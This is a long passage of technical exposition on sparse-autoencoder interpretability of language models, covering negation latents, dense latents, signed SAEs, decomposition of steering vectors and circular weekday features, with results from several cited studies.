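A few latents can stand in for a task vector at one layer, but the model uses many more to carry out the whole task. Kharlapenko and colleagues searched layers 10 to 17 for the latents that matter for each task, counting a latent separately for each type of token, such as arrows or answers. On average, they had to keep about 500 of these latent-token pairs to preserve 60% of the model's performance on a task, where 0% is its performance with none of the pairs. When they restricted the test to layers 11 and 12, about 10–60 pairs were enough.

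### An output that ten neurons compute together

Cleaning succeeded by using the model's later layers, and a small example shows why the activations alone may not be enough. Suppose that a layer receives a number x between 0 and 10 and has to pass on x². It has ten neurons, and neuron k computes hₖ = ReLU(x − k), with k running from 0 to 9. The layer can then approximate the square as

x² ≈ h₀ + 2h₁ + 2h₂ + … + 2h₉

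This is exact for whole numbers. At x = 3, for example, it gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The rest of the model uses only the direction (1, 2, 2, …, 2), to which all ten neurons contribute. Its cosine similarity with any single neuron is at most 0.33.

If we change the output weights to (1, 0, 0, …, 0), the layer passes on x instead of x². The neurons still compute the same values, so an SAE trained on them learns the same dictionary. That dictionary therefore can't show which of the two directions the model uses. This information is in the output weights and in the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons, which is one reason to build a basis from downstream effects.

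A real layer might compute tens of thousands of such functions at once, using overlapping groups of neurons. Latents trained on its activations could then look meaningful because they respond to the right inputs for each function, without matching what the next layer uses. The problem is less severe once the layer has added its result to the residual stream, where x² can have a single direction. An operator may likewise be spread out while the model computes it and become compact afterwards.

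### Negation as a compact operator

Some operators do have compact representations in SAEs, and negation is the best-documented case. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B logical problems with invented words, so that it could not rely on knowledge of real ones. They found a sparse set of latents at layer 10 that were active for "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and could use them to invert the model's logical state. This is good evidence for a general operator, because a latent that recognized only one word would not respond to all four. However, ablating latents in earlier layers weakened the later representations by only about 40%, so much of the signal does not depend on those latents.

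Tariq and colleagues found no such abstraction in GPT-2 Small, which did little better than chance on their problems. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's handling of negation to a small group of attention heads in its middle layers. The results are compatible because a model can change its predictions after "not" without being able to solve logical problems.

A single latent can be enough to control negation in translation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, compared pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence with "not". The average difference between their activations is a direction v, which an SAE splits into

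v = Σ δᵢdᵢ + Δe

where δᵢ is the average difference in the value of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and Δe is the average difference in the reconstruction error. An operator is compact if a few terms of the sum have most of its effect on the model. It is spread out if the effect requires many terms, and if Δe is important, no set of latents is enough.

Nguyen and colleagues added or subtracted one latent's direction throughout the original sentence while the model translated it. They counted a success only if the translation switched between affirmative and negative and otherwise kept its content. They chose one latent per model using only English sentences.

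| Model | Negation added | Negation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91–97% | 91–96% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93–99% | 94–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72–90% | 57–92% |

The ranges cover sentences in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. Random directions of the same length as v never added negation and removed it at most 8% of the time. The chosen latents also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, and they did about as well as the full direction v in the Gemma and Qwen models.

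These latents were the best found in a search, though. Only a few layers in each model had latents that worked, and even in those layers, most of the latents Nguyen and colleagues tested had little effect on negation. The interventions were also strong. In the Gemma layer with the chosen latent, adding twice the average difference v introduced negation in 9.2% of English sentences, and adding four times the difference did so in 96.9%. The researchers matched the strength of the single-latent interventions to four times the difference. They showed that one latent can trigger negation but did not test whether the model still handles negation when that latent is set to zero.

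Processing in later layers may explain why the layer matters so much. *How Language Models Compute Negation* finds that Gemma-3 and Qwen3 first combine negation with information about the relation in question and then pass the result to the position of the answer, rather than using a separate switch to reverse a factual answer at the end. According to *How Language Models Process Negation*, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B partly suppress the negated concept but mostly construct a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. After such a step, negation is no longer separate from the content it applies to. This fits another result from the translation experiments, in which linear probes could still detect negation in many layers where adding v no longer controlled it.

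### Latents for concepts and latents for functions

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) directly compare content and operators in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They use terms from programming, calling a latent value-like if it carries stable information, such as the country a city is in, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word.

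They used four tasks to look for pointer-like latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The model had to copy the word that followed an earlier sequence, give the label that the prompt had attached to certain words, apply a rule about invented things ("Every storpist is a stopin"), or translate a word. For each task, they selected the latents in three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, that were active on at least 90% of the examples across many different prompts. They then removed the selected latents together. The table shows how many they removed and the model's remaining accuracy on examples it had originally answered correctly.

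| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 latents, 95.7% | 5 latents, 65.1% | 4 latents, 64.3% |
| Labels | 25 latents, 76.5% | 9 latents, 18.4% | 14 latents, 19.9% |
| Invented rules | 78 latents, 71.3% | 22 latents, 47.1% | 20 latents, 17.9% |
| Translation | 27 latents, 89.9% | 14 latents, 72.9% | 16 latents, 66.0% |

Removing the same number of other latents with similar activity left average accuracy at 92% or higher in every case. Small sets of latents can therefore be important to an operation, but the number depends on the SAE. Removing 20 Matryoshka latents almost eliminated the model's ability to apply invented rules, while removing 78 ReLU latents left most of it intact. The model and layer were the same, so at least part of the spread across latents comes from the SAE.

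Hoang and colleagues also removed latents one at a time in different contexts and compared the changes in the model's scores for possible next words. They had selected latents 239 times across the tasks and SAEs, with some latents selected for several tasks. In 159 cases, the changes fitted none of the patterns they tested for, and in 74 they were scattered over many directions. Only three latents had effects that consistently pointed in one direction.

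This doesn't necessarily mean that the latents are poor units. A latent for copying should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects on particular words should vary. But a latent with no consistent function would look the same in this test. A more informative test would check whether the latent improves copying whatever the word is, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did for their executors. Value-like latents more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, but even their effects rarely had a single consistent direction.

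The selected latents may also be less specific than the term "pointer-like" suggests. The selection required them to be active in a task but did not exclude latents that are also active elsewhere, so some could be active on most text. The comparison with similarly active latents makes it unlikely that frequent activity alone explains the loss of accuracy, but it does not show what each latent does.

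### When an operator is compact

Like a concept, an operator is more likely to have its own latent if it is common in the SAE's training text and adds a similar direction each time. Negation is common and usually has an explicit marker. The Gemma latent that Nguyen and colleagues selected was active mainly on these markers, including "not" in English and "pas" in French. Kharlapenko and colleagues similarly report that how clear an executor looks depends on how much of the training text resembles its task. Web text contains many pairs of opposites, but probably few passages in which a writer repeatedly picks the second item from a list of four.

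The scope of the operation matters too. Translation into a particular language can use one latent for translating and another for the target language, as a factored dictionary would. A broad ability such as reasoning may have no latent at all. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined 40 latents in Gemma-2-9B that had seemed associated with reasoning and did not depend mainly on particular tokens. None passed a test designed to rule out other explanations.

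Larger dictionaries do not necessarily make operators more compact. For Gemma 2 2B, Kharlapenko and colleagues found more latents with a strong effect in each cleaned task vector with SAEs of about 65,000 latents than with SAEs of about 16,000. They note that too low a sparsity penalty could have caused this, but feature splitting would too.

The number of latents involved also depends on whether researchers try to start an operation or stop it. One latent is enough to start an operation if later layers respond by carrying it out, but stopping the operation requires removing every route by which the model can perform the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues often found several competing executors and detectors for a single task, and they had to remove several hundred latents before performance broke down.

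## Directions that are always on or have a negative side: dense latents and steering vectors

To remove negation from a sentence, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a latent's direction from the model's activations. An SAE cannot subtract directions when it reconstructs an activation, because its latents never have negative values. Suppose that a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, a and b, and that the SAE has to reconstruct the vector

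0.6a − 0.8b

With only these two latents, the best reconstruction is 0.6a, which leaves 64% of the vector's squared length unexplained. If the dictionary also has a latent pointing along −b, the reconstruction can be exact, so a variable with two poles takes up two latents.

### Latents with a sign

One solution, proposed by Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) in *AbsTopK*, is an SAE that allows negative values and keeps the k scores farthest from zero, positive or negative. One of its latents is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. The design usually reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and was slightly better for steering. On HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, steering at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 78.2 with TopK and 80.6 with difference in means.

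Better reconstruction with signed latents is only weak evidence that the model's variables have two poles, because two unrelated features can also point in opposite directions. If they never occur together, a model can represent one as d and the other as −d, and a ReLU along each direction recovers both without interference. Two ordinary latents would then describe the model correctly, while a signed latent would merge two separate features.

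In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested what the two sides of signed latents mean. They trained signed SAEs on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B whose explained variance was within 2.5 percentage points of that of non-negative SAEs with twice as many latents. Two language models judged texts from both sides of 150 latents without knowing where the texts came from. The judges agreed on 135 latents, and found opposite meanings in only two of them. They found the sides unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for sides taken from different latents at random (65%). For AbsTopK latents, the sides were unrelated in 59% of cases, so the "man" and "woman" latent is not typical. Some of these verdicts may reflect texts that are hard to interpret, since both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents.

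The same signed latents had much more consistent effects on the output. Wieciech and colleagues pushed each latent to a high positive and a high negative value and compared the resulting changes in the model's predictions, using a score that is 1 when the changes are exact opposites. Signed latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, so pushing either way changed the predictions similarly. Pairs of nearly opposite latents from a non-negative SAE also had negative scores, between −0.38 and −0.71. Two latents that point in nearly opposite directions are therefore not necessarily two halves of one variable.

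### Why some latents are active so often

Needing two latents per line matters most for variables that always have a value, such as a token's position in its sentence. The decoder bias can supply the variable's average, so the latents only have to represent deviations above and below it. If the deviations are normally distributed and each latent becomes active half a standard deviation from the average, one latent is active on 31% of tokens and its opposite on another 31%.

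SAEs contain many dense latents, commonly defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. The usual sparsity penalty does little to prevent them. Smith and colleagues point out that a penalty on L0 depends only on how often latents are active on average, so one latent active on 40% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 400 latents active on 0.1% each. Many dense latents seem uninterpretable, and it was unclear whether they came from the model or from the way SAEs are trained.

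In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training produces dense latents regardless of what is in the activations. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they did the same with the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than either the original or the comparison SAE, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If training always made some latents dense, new ones should have appeared. The result shows that dense latents come from something in the activations, but not that the model uses those directions.

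Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs, as the example of position would predict. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and took the highest product as the latent's score. The product is close to 1 if both pairs of directions are nearly opposite. Near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but there were none among these latents. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small and in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. According to the abstract of *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, the two members of a pair are never active together.

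### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues examined the Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B to find out what dense latents represent. They sorted these latents into six classes with the following tests.

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Position | The activation along the latent's direction rises or falls with distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text (rank correlation above 0.4 in size). |
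| Context-binding | When steering changes the topic of the model's text, it changes to the expected topic more than 75% of the time. |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten directions that the model's output layer comes closest to ignoring. |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character. |
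| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent is active (AUROC above 0.75). |
| Principal-component | The latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most. |

Several of these classes concern information relevant to almost every token. For example, predicting a period requires information about how far into the sentence the model is. The latents for paragraph position did not respond to line breaks the researchers added as formatting, which suggests that these latents track real paragraph boundaries. Alphabet latents concern the first letter of the next token, unlike the latents in the spelling experiments, which concern the current word. Of the 114 alphabet latents at layer 25, 21 were dense, and they made up a fifth of all dense latents at that layer.

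The principal-component class explains less about what its latents represent. Training strongly rewards an SAE for reconstructing the direction of greatest variance, whatever that direction means, and Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret the latents that reconstruct it. The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents.

### A latent that controls the model's confidence

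The nullspace class is the clearest evidence that a dense latent can have a function. Some directions in the final activation have almost no effect on the score the output layer gives each possible next token. Very few latents at layer 25 align with these directions, but three-quarters of those that do are dense, and these make up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

A direction that the output layer ignores can still affect predictions through RMSNorm, which rescales the activation to a standard length before the output layer. Suppose the part of an activation that affects the scores has length 3. On its own, it would be rescaled to the full standard length. Adding a perpendicular part of length 4 that the output layer ignores gives the whole activation length 5, so the useful part is rescaled to only 3/5 of the standard length, and all differences between scores shrink to 3/5 of their size.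 If one token led another by 2.0, its lead falls to 1.2, and its probability in a choice between the two falls from 88% to 77%. Increasing the ignored part therefore makes the model less confident without favoring any token.

Sun and colleagues found that latent 14325 fits this account. They replaced the activation's component along this latent's direction with a constant and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Entropy fell, and the change was much larger than for 50 random latents. The effect was much smaller when they held the RMSNorm scale fixed. On ordinary text, the combined activity of this latent and its opposite also correlated strongly with entropy.

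Every prediction has some level of confidence, which can be above or below average, so confidence violates the SAE's assumptions that features are rarely active and never negative. The SAE still represented it with a pair of latents. However, other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so classifying a latent as nullspace does not establish what it does.

### Latents whose topic depends on the passage

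Context-binding latents are harder to describe because their meaning seems to change between texts. In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long stretches of text, and the active member of a pair often switches when the topic changes. In one text, for example, latent 7541 at layer 12 seems to track facts about casinos, and its pair, latent 2009, the search for a buyer. In another text, they seem to track healthcare and a press conference.

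Sun and colleagues used steering to test whether these directions affect what the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair had been active. The model then continued the text three times, once normally and once steered toward each latent. To steer, they removed both latents' directions from the activation and added the chosen one at twice its earlier strength in that text. A language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation was more like, with "unclear" as a third option.

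For several pairs, when steering changed the judge's verdict, the change was usually in the right direction. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes were in the right direction, compared with about half if the direction of steering made no difference. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2–5% of continuations unclear when the example phrases came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts.

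The rise in unclear verdicts is limited evidence, because any continuation is likely to resemble phrases from its own text more than phrases from other texts. Running the same comparison on a latent with a fixed topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, would be a useful control, because its examples should be recognizable in any text. The changes in direction are better evidence, because both latents' phrases came from the same text and the judge still matched the steered continuations to the right phrases.

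Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most, from many sources, and describing what they have in common. This assumes the latent means the same thing in all of them. Sun and colleagues had a language model label latent 7541. The labels were specific when the examples came from one text, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, but vague when they came from different texts, such as lists of related items. The specific labels are wrong for other texts, and the vague ones do not predict what the model under study will write.

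A better label might describe a role, such as "the first of the two topics in this passage". The latent would work like a variable in a computer program, which has a fixed name but a different value each time the program runs. The model could mark tokens about one topic with a positive value and tokens about the other with a negative value, and later layers could retrieve content from earlier tokens with the same mark. Sun and colleagues have not shown that the model does this, and they cannot rule out that the direction has one abstract meaning that is hard to put into words. If the role account is right, a researcher could not tell what the latent stands for without the earlier text. A monitor for healthcare discussions could not rely on latent 7541, even though steering with it can make the model write about healthcare.

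### Steering vectors and the wrong way to encode them

Negative coefficients also cause problems when researchers use an SAE to interpret a steering vector. Such a vector is usually the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that show a behavior and on prompts that do not. Early attempts to decompose these vectors into latents had mixed results. In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda found a single latent in GPT-2 XL that improved on an existing steering vector for anger, but they could only partly interpret a vector for weddings.

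Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why passing a steering vector through an SAE gives misleading results. Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, which they made from 340 prompt pairs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

The first problem is that a steering vector lacks some components that activations contain whatever the text is about. The SAE's encoder has biases that offset these components, but subtracting one average activation from another removes them, so nothing cancels the biases. The strongest latent for the corrigibility vector, number 4888, had a value of 95. When Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector of zeros, the same latent had a value of 89, and four of the five strongest latents were the same for both vectors, so the latent values mostly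 reflected the encoder's biases. Making the steering vector longer does not solve this, because it does not restore the missing components.

The second problem is that the SAE cannot assign negative coefficients. Of the latents that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behavior, so they should have negative coefficients in the steering vector. The SAE sets these coefficients to zero and may activate other latents instead. For example, latent 14004 was active mainly on the prompts without the behavior. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 3517, so a vector that points away from latent 14004 points largely toward latent 3517. The SAE gave latent 14004 a value of zero and activated latent 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts.

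Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding the activations first and subtracting afterwards, so that the SAE only encodes ordinary activations. Nguyen and colleagues later used this decomposition for negation. A latent's coefficient is the difference between its average values on the two sets of prompts, so it can be negative even though the latent's value on any single activation cannot. For example, this method can represent the vector 0.6a − 0.8b if a is on average 0.6 higher on one set of prompts and b is 0.8 higher on the other.

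Later researchers have adopted versions of this approach. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a baseline that keeps only the largest positive and most negative differences. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a small SAE on steering vectors instead of activations. This avoids the unusual inputs, but researchers then have to work out what the new directions mean.

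*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four ways of choosing which latents to add and which to subtract. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, all four steered sentiment and reduced toxicity better than the plain difference between activations. For example, success at steering Llama's sentiment rose from 45% to 60%. On a third task, involving conflicting knowledge, they did better than this baseline in Llama but slightly worse in Gemma. These results are more favorable to SAEs than those of Wu and colleagues, who steered with one latent per concept.

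However, successful steering is not evidence that the latents explain the original vector. Liu and colleagues give each latent its average value on the set of prompts where it is more active, instead of the difference between its averages on the two sets, so their vectors do not reconstruct the original. The choice of latents is also uncertain. When they replaced half of the 100 highest-ranked latents with random ones from ranks 50 to 150, some of the new sets steered better than the original 100. They attribute this partly to feature splitting, which spreads a concept over similar latents with very different ranks. Giving weight to the neighbors of high-ranked latents brought further gains, most of them small.

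### Whether a sparse code suits dense variables

Encoding before subtracting allows negative coefficients, but it does not help with variables that are active on nearly every token. The dense latents may mean that SAEs can represent such variables despite the sparsity penalty, or that a sparse code is the wrong description of them even when it reconstructs them well.

The second reading has a mathematical basis. Sparsity helps an SAE find the right directions only if the wrong ones would need more active latents. Suppose that two features have perpendicular directions and never occur together. A dictionary with these directions needs one active latent each time, while a dictionary with both directions rotated by 45 degrees needs two, so training favors the first. Now suppose that both features are nonzero on every token, and that the dictionary has separate latents for the positive and negative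 sides of each direction. The original and rotated directions then both need two active latents per token and reconstruct equally well, so minimizing L0 doesn't favor the directions that the model uses.

This fits *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that dense latents may span the model's dense variables without aligning with them. They suggest this may be one reason latents for sentence position and paragraph position are hard to tell apart, although periods and line breaks also tend to occur together.

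Removing dense latents could make an SAE's dictionary a worse description of the model's features. Smith and colleagues added a term to the sparsity penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. The term is four times as large for one latent active on 40% of tokens as for four latents active on 10% each (0.16 against 0.04), although both options add the same amount to L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated dense latents with only a small loss in reconstruction. Interpretability scores, weighted by how often each latent is active, stayed about the same or improved. But the team was unsure whether the penalty had only split each dense latent into several less frequent ones that were just as hard to interpret. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a commenter objected that if dense latents are directions in a real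 dense subspace, splitting them moves the dictionary further from the model's features. One of the researchers replied that this was plausible.

The evidence supports the first reading for dense subspaces, which SAEs find consistently, and the second for most individual dense latents. Latent 14325 is an exception because its effect on entropy ties it to a particular function. Sun and colleagues identified that function by testing a specific hypothesis about the output layer, not from the latent's sparsity. They also suspect that some unexplained dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. A penalty that breaks up these mixtures might be an improvement, but no test yet reliably distinguishes them from latents that represent dense variables.

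## Curved and multi-dimensional features: days of the week

In GPT-2 small, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle, in calendar order. The months of the year and the years of the twentieth century also form circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to find these circles and similar ones for days and months in Mistral 7B. A circle spans two dimensions, so no single latent can represent a position on it.

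The circles became visible only when Engels and colleagues looked at groups of latents. In the simplest version of their method, they linked latents whose decoder directions had a high cosine similarity and treated each connected group as a cluster. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted them along their directions of greatest variation. The circle usually appeared in the second and third directions. The first tracked how strongly the cluster was active. This strength also set the circle's radius, so the full shape is more like a cone.

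### When a feature has more than one dimension

Any two latents with different directions span a plane, so a definition has to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from a pair of ordinary ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
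- The parts are never active at the same time. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are either statistically independent or almost never nonzero at the same time. A circle is irreducible because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two values, and both coordinates are nonzero at almost every point.

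Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. The weekday cluster had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, making it less reducible than a typical cluster. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th on a score combining both indices. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few other interpretable examples. Their definition is purely statistical, so a high score does not show that the model uses the feature.

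### Arithmetic with weekdays

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar problems about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems correctly, so having the circles does not guarantee that a model can calculate with them.

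In Mistral and Llama, they trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day's token to the point

(cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7)

where a is the number of the day. They then replaced this point with another day's point and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Two dimensions therefore carried most of what later layers needed to know about the day.

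They also moved Mistral's activation to other points in the plane, both inside and outside the circle, and found that the day was encoded in the angle. This result fits a model that treats the weekday as an angle, but it also fits one that compares the activation with seven fixed directions and picks the closest, because the closest direction depends only on the angle too. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" provide some evidence for a continuous variable, since their activations in Mistral lie between those for Monday and Tuesday, but this doesn't show how later layers read the activations.

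The plane that Engels and colleagues found by clustering latents worked nearly as well for these interventions as the probe's plane. At layer 8 of Mistral, the original answer's average lead over the new one fell to −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the probe's. When they applied the same planes at layer 6, the lead was −2.32 with the SAE's plane and 0.03 with the probe's, so the SAE's plane transferred much better. A group of latents can evidently locate a feature even if no single latent corresponds to it.

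Choosing the wrong unit would still make the model's computation look more complicated than it is. If the model uses the angle, adding two days is a rotation by 4π/7, whatever the starting day. Describing the same step with seven weekday latents takes seven separate rules, from "Monday becomes Wednesday" to "Sunday becomes Tuesday". A list of latents also leaves out the order of the days. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* uses the weekday circle to argue that superposition does not fully explain activations, because the specific locations of feature directions also carry information.

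### The cost of covering a circle with single directions

Suppose that an SAE covers a circle with m latents in evenly spaced directions, and that only one can be active at a time. No point on the circle is more than π/m radians from the nearest direction. One latent can reproduce only the part of the activation that lies along its own direction, so the worst error, as a share of the circle's radius, is

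sin(π/m)

With seven latents, the error can reach 43%. Keeping it to 10% takes 32 latents, and 5% takes 63. (Weekdays are an easy case, because most of their activations cluster around seven points, and seven latents aimed at those points would have little error.)

The cost rises steeply with dimension. On a sphere in three dimensions, each latent covers a small cap, and comparing the cap's area with the sphere's gives a minimum of about 400 latents for an error of 10% and about 1,600 for 5%. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general lower bound. If a feature varies in every direction of a d-dimensional subspace, at least within some region, and the SAE uses at most k latents at a time for it, the number of latents needed is at least

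C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

Here t is the length of the feature's vector, ε is the largest error allowed, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. With one active latent, the exponent is d − 1, so halving the error of a six-dimensional feature multiplies the bound by 32. With two active latents, the exponent falls to 2 and the bound is multiplied by only 4. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions reconstructs the feature exactly. (The bound allows negative coefficients, unlike an ordinary SAE.)

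Here k limits the number of latents active for a single feature, not for the whole activation. An SAE with an L0 of 60 can usually use two active latents to represent a weekday. Four latents in total are then enough to cover the circle, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. Geometry alone therefore doesn't force an SAE to split the circle into dozens of pieces.

Spreading more latents around a circle lowers the L1 penalty even when four latents, one for each end of the two axes, can already reconstruct every point. On a circle of radius 1, the values of those four latents add up to 1 at the ends of the axes and √2 halfway between them, with an average of about 1.27. With 32 evenly spaced latents, the two nearest to any point can reconstruct it exactly with values that add up to no more than 1.005, which cuts the penalty by about a fifth. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that,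 when the penalty is not too strong, adding any new direction within a feature's subspace lowers the L1 loss, even if the dictionary already has a basis for that subspace. The proof assumes that the SAE finds the best coefficients for every activation, and it does not cover TopK SAEs.

In TopK SAEs, the limit on active latents matters more. Dalili and Mahdavi trained them on artificial activations, each the sum of four features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. With 64 active latents allowed, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, or 8 for a four-dimensional feature and 32 for a 16-dimensional one. With only 32 allowed, it still used 8 for four-dimensional features, but spread 16-dimensional ones over 647 on average. Its reconstructions of the larger features explained only 47% of their variance. This would be expected if each dimension needs one active latent, because two 16-dimensional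 features would then use all 32.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

A curve or curved surface in activation space is often called a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways for an SAE to represent one. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same group is active at every point. The four axis latents come close to this, except that if latents cannot be negative, different ones are active at the two ends of each axis. In shattering, each latent is active only in its own region of the manifold. Dilution lies between the two: many latents overlap, and several are active at each point. The paper uses "tiling" for both shattering and dilution.

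They prove that a good reconstruction guarantees capture if the dictionary contains a basis for the subspace and no two dictionary directions are too similar. For a circle, the cosine similarity between any two directions must be below 1/3. Trained dictionaries often fail this condition because they contain near-duplicates. The theorem also assumes an ideal method for choosing the active latents, whereas an SAE's encoder chooses them in a single step.

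To see which of the three occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was a sum of four shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs that had 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about 4 active latents. With fewer, they used the same latents for unrelated shapes, and with many more, they covered each shape with redundant latents. But four active latents is only one per shape on average, and most of the shapes occupy two to four dimensions, so even the best setting may have fallen well short of full capture.

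They then trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations for concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperatures, ages, years, colors and days of the week. When they moved activations step by step from one value to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the matching words changed smoothly. These shapes therefore affect what the model predicts.

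For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues repeatedly added the latent that explained the most remaining variation. The share explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupies, so none of the SAE types achieved compact capture on average. Individual latents covered overlapping regions, a pattern called dilution. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same work, one latent on the temperature curve is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another at the opposite end concerns extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither suggests that the model has a temperature scale.

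Dilution may be one reason why steering with a single latent is often unreliable. Adding a latent's direction moves the activation in a straight line, which soon leaves a curved manifold. Bhalla and colleagues did not test how much of the unreliability this explains.

### Finding the latents that belong together

To find all the latents for a feature spread over several of them, Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity. This works best when the SAE has split the feature finely. With 32 latents evenly spaced around a circle, neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the method can link the whole circle into one group, even though latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions. With only four latents along the axes, neighbors are perpendicular, and the method would treat them as unrelated.

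Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active instead. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, so that a dense latent does not appear to be connected to everything. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after allowing for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together, as in capture, and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active, as in shattering. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links. An algorithm then groups latents with strong links, whatever their sign.

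In a test with three latents each for colors, days and temperature, the Ising links separated the three concepts clearly, but cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, did about as well as the Ising model. The test used only nine latents, which the researchers had chosen for their relevance to the three concepts. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, as well as an unfamiliar group that seems to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern of links less clear.

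### Do curved features crowd out rare ones?

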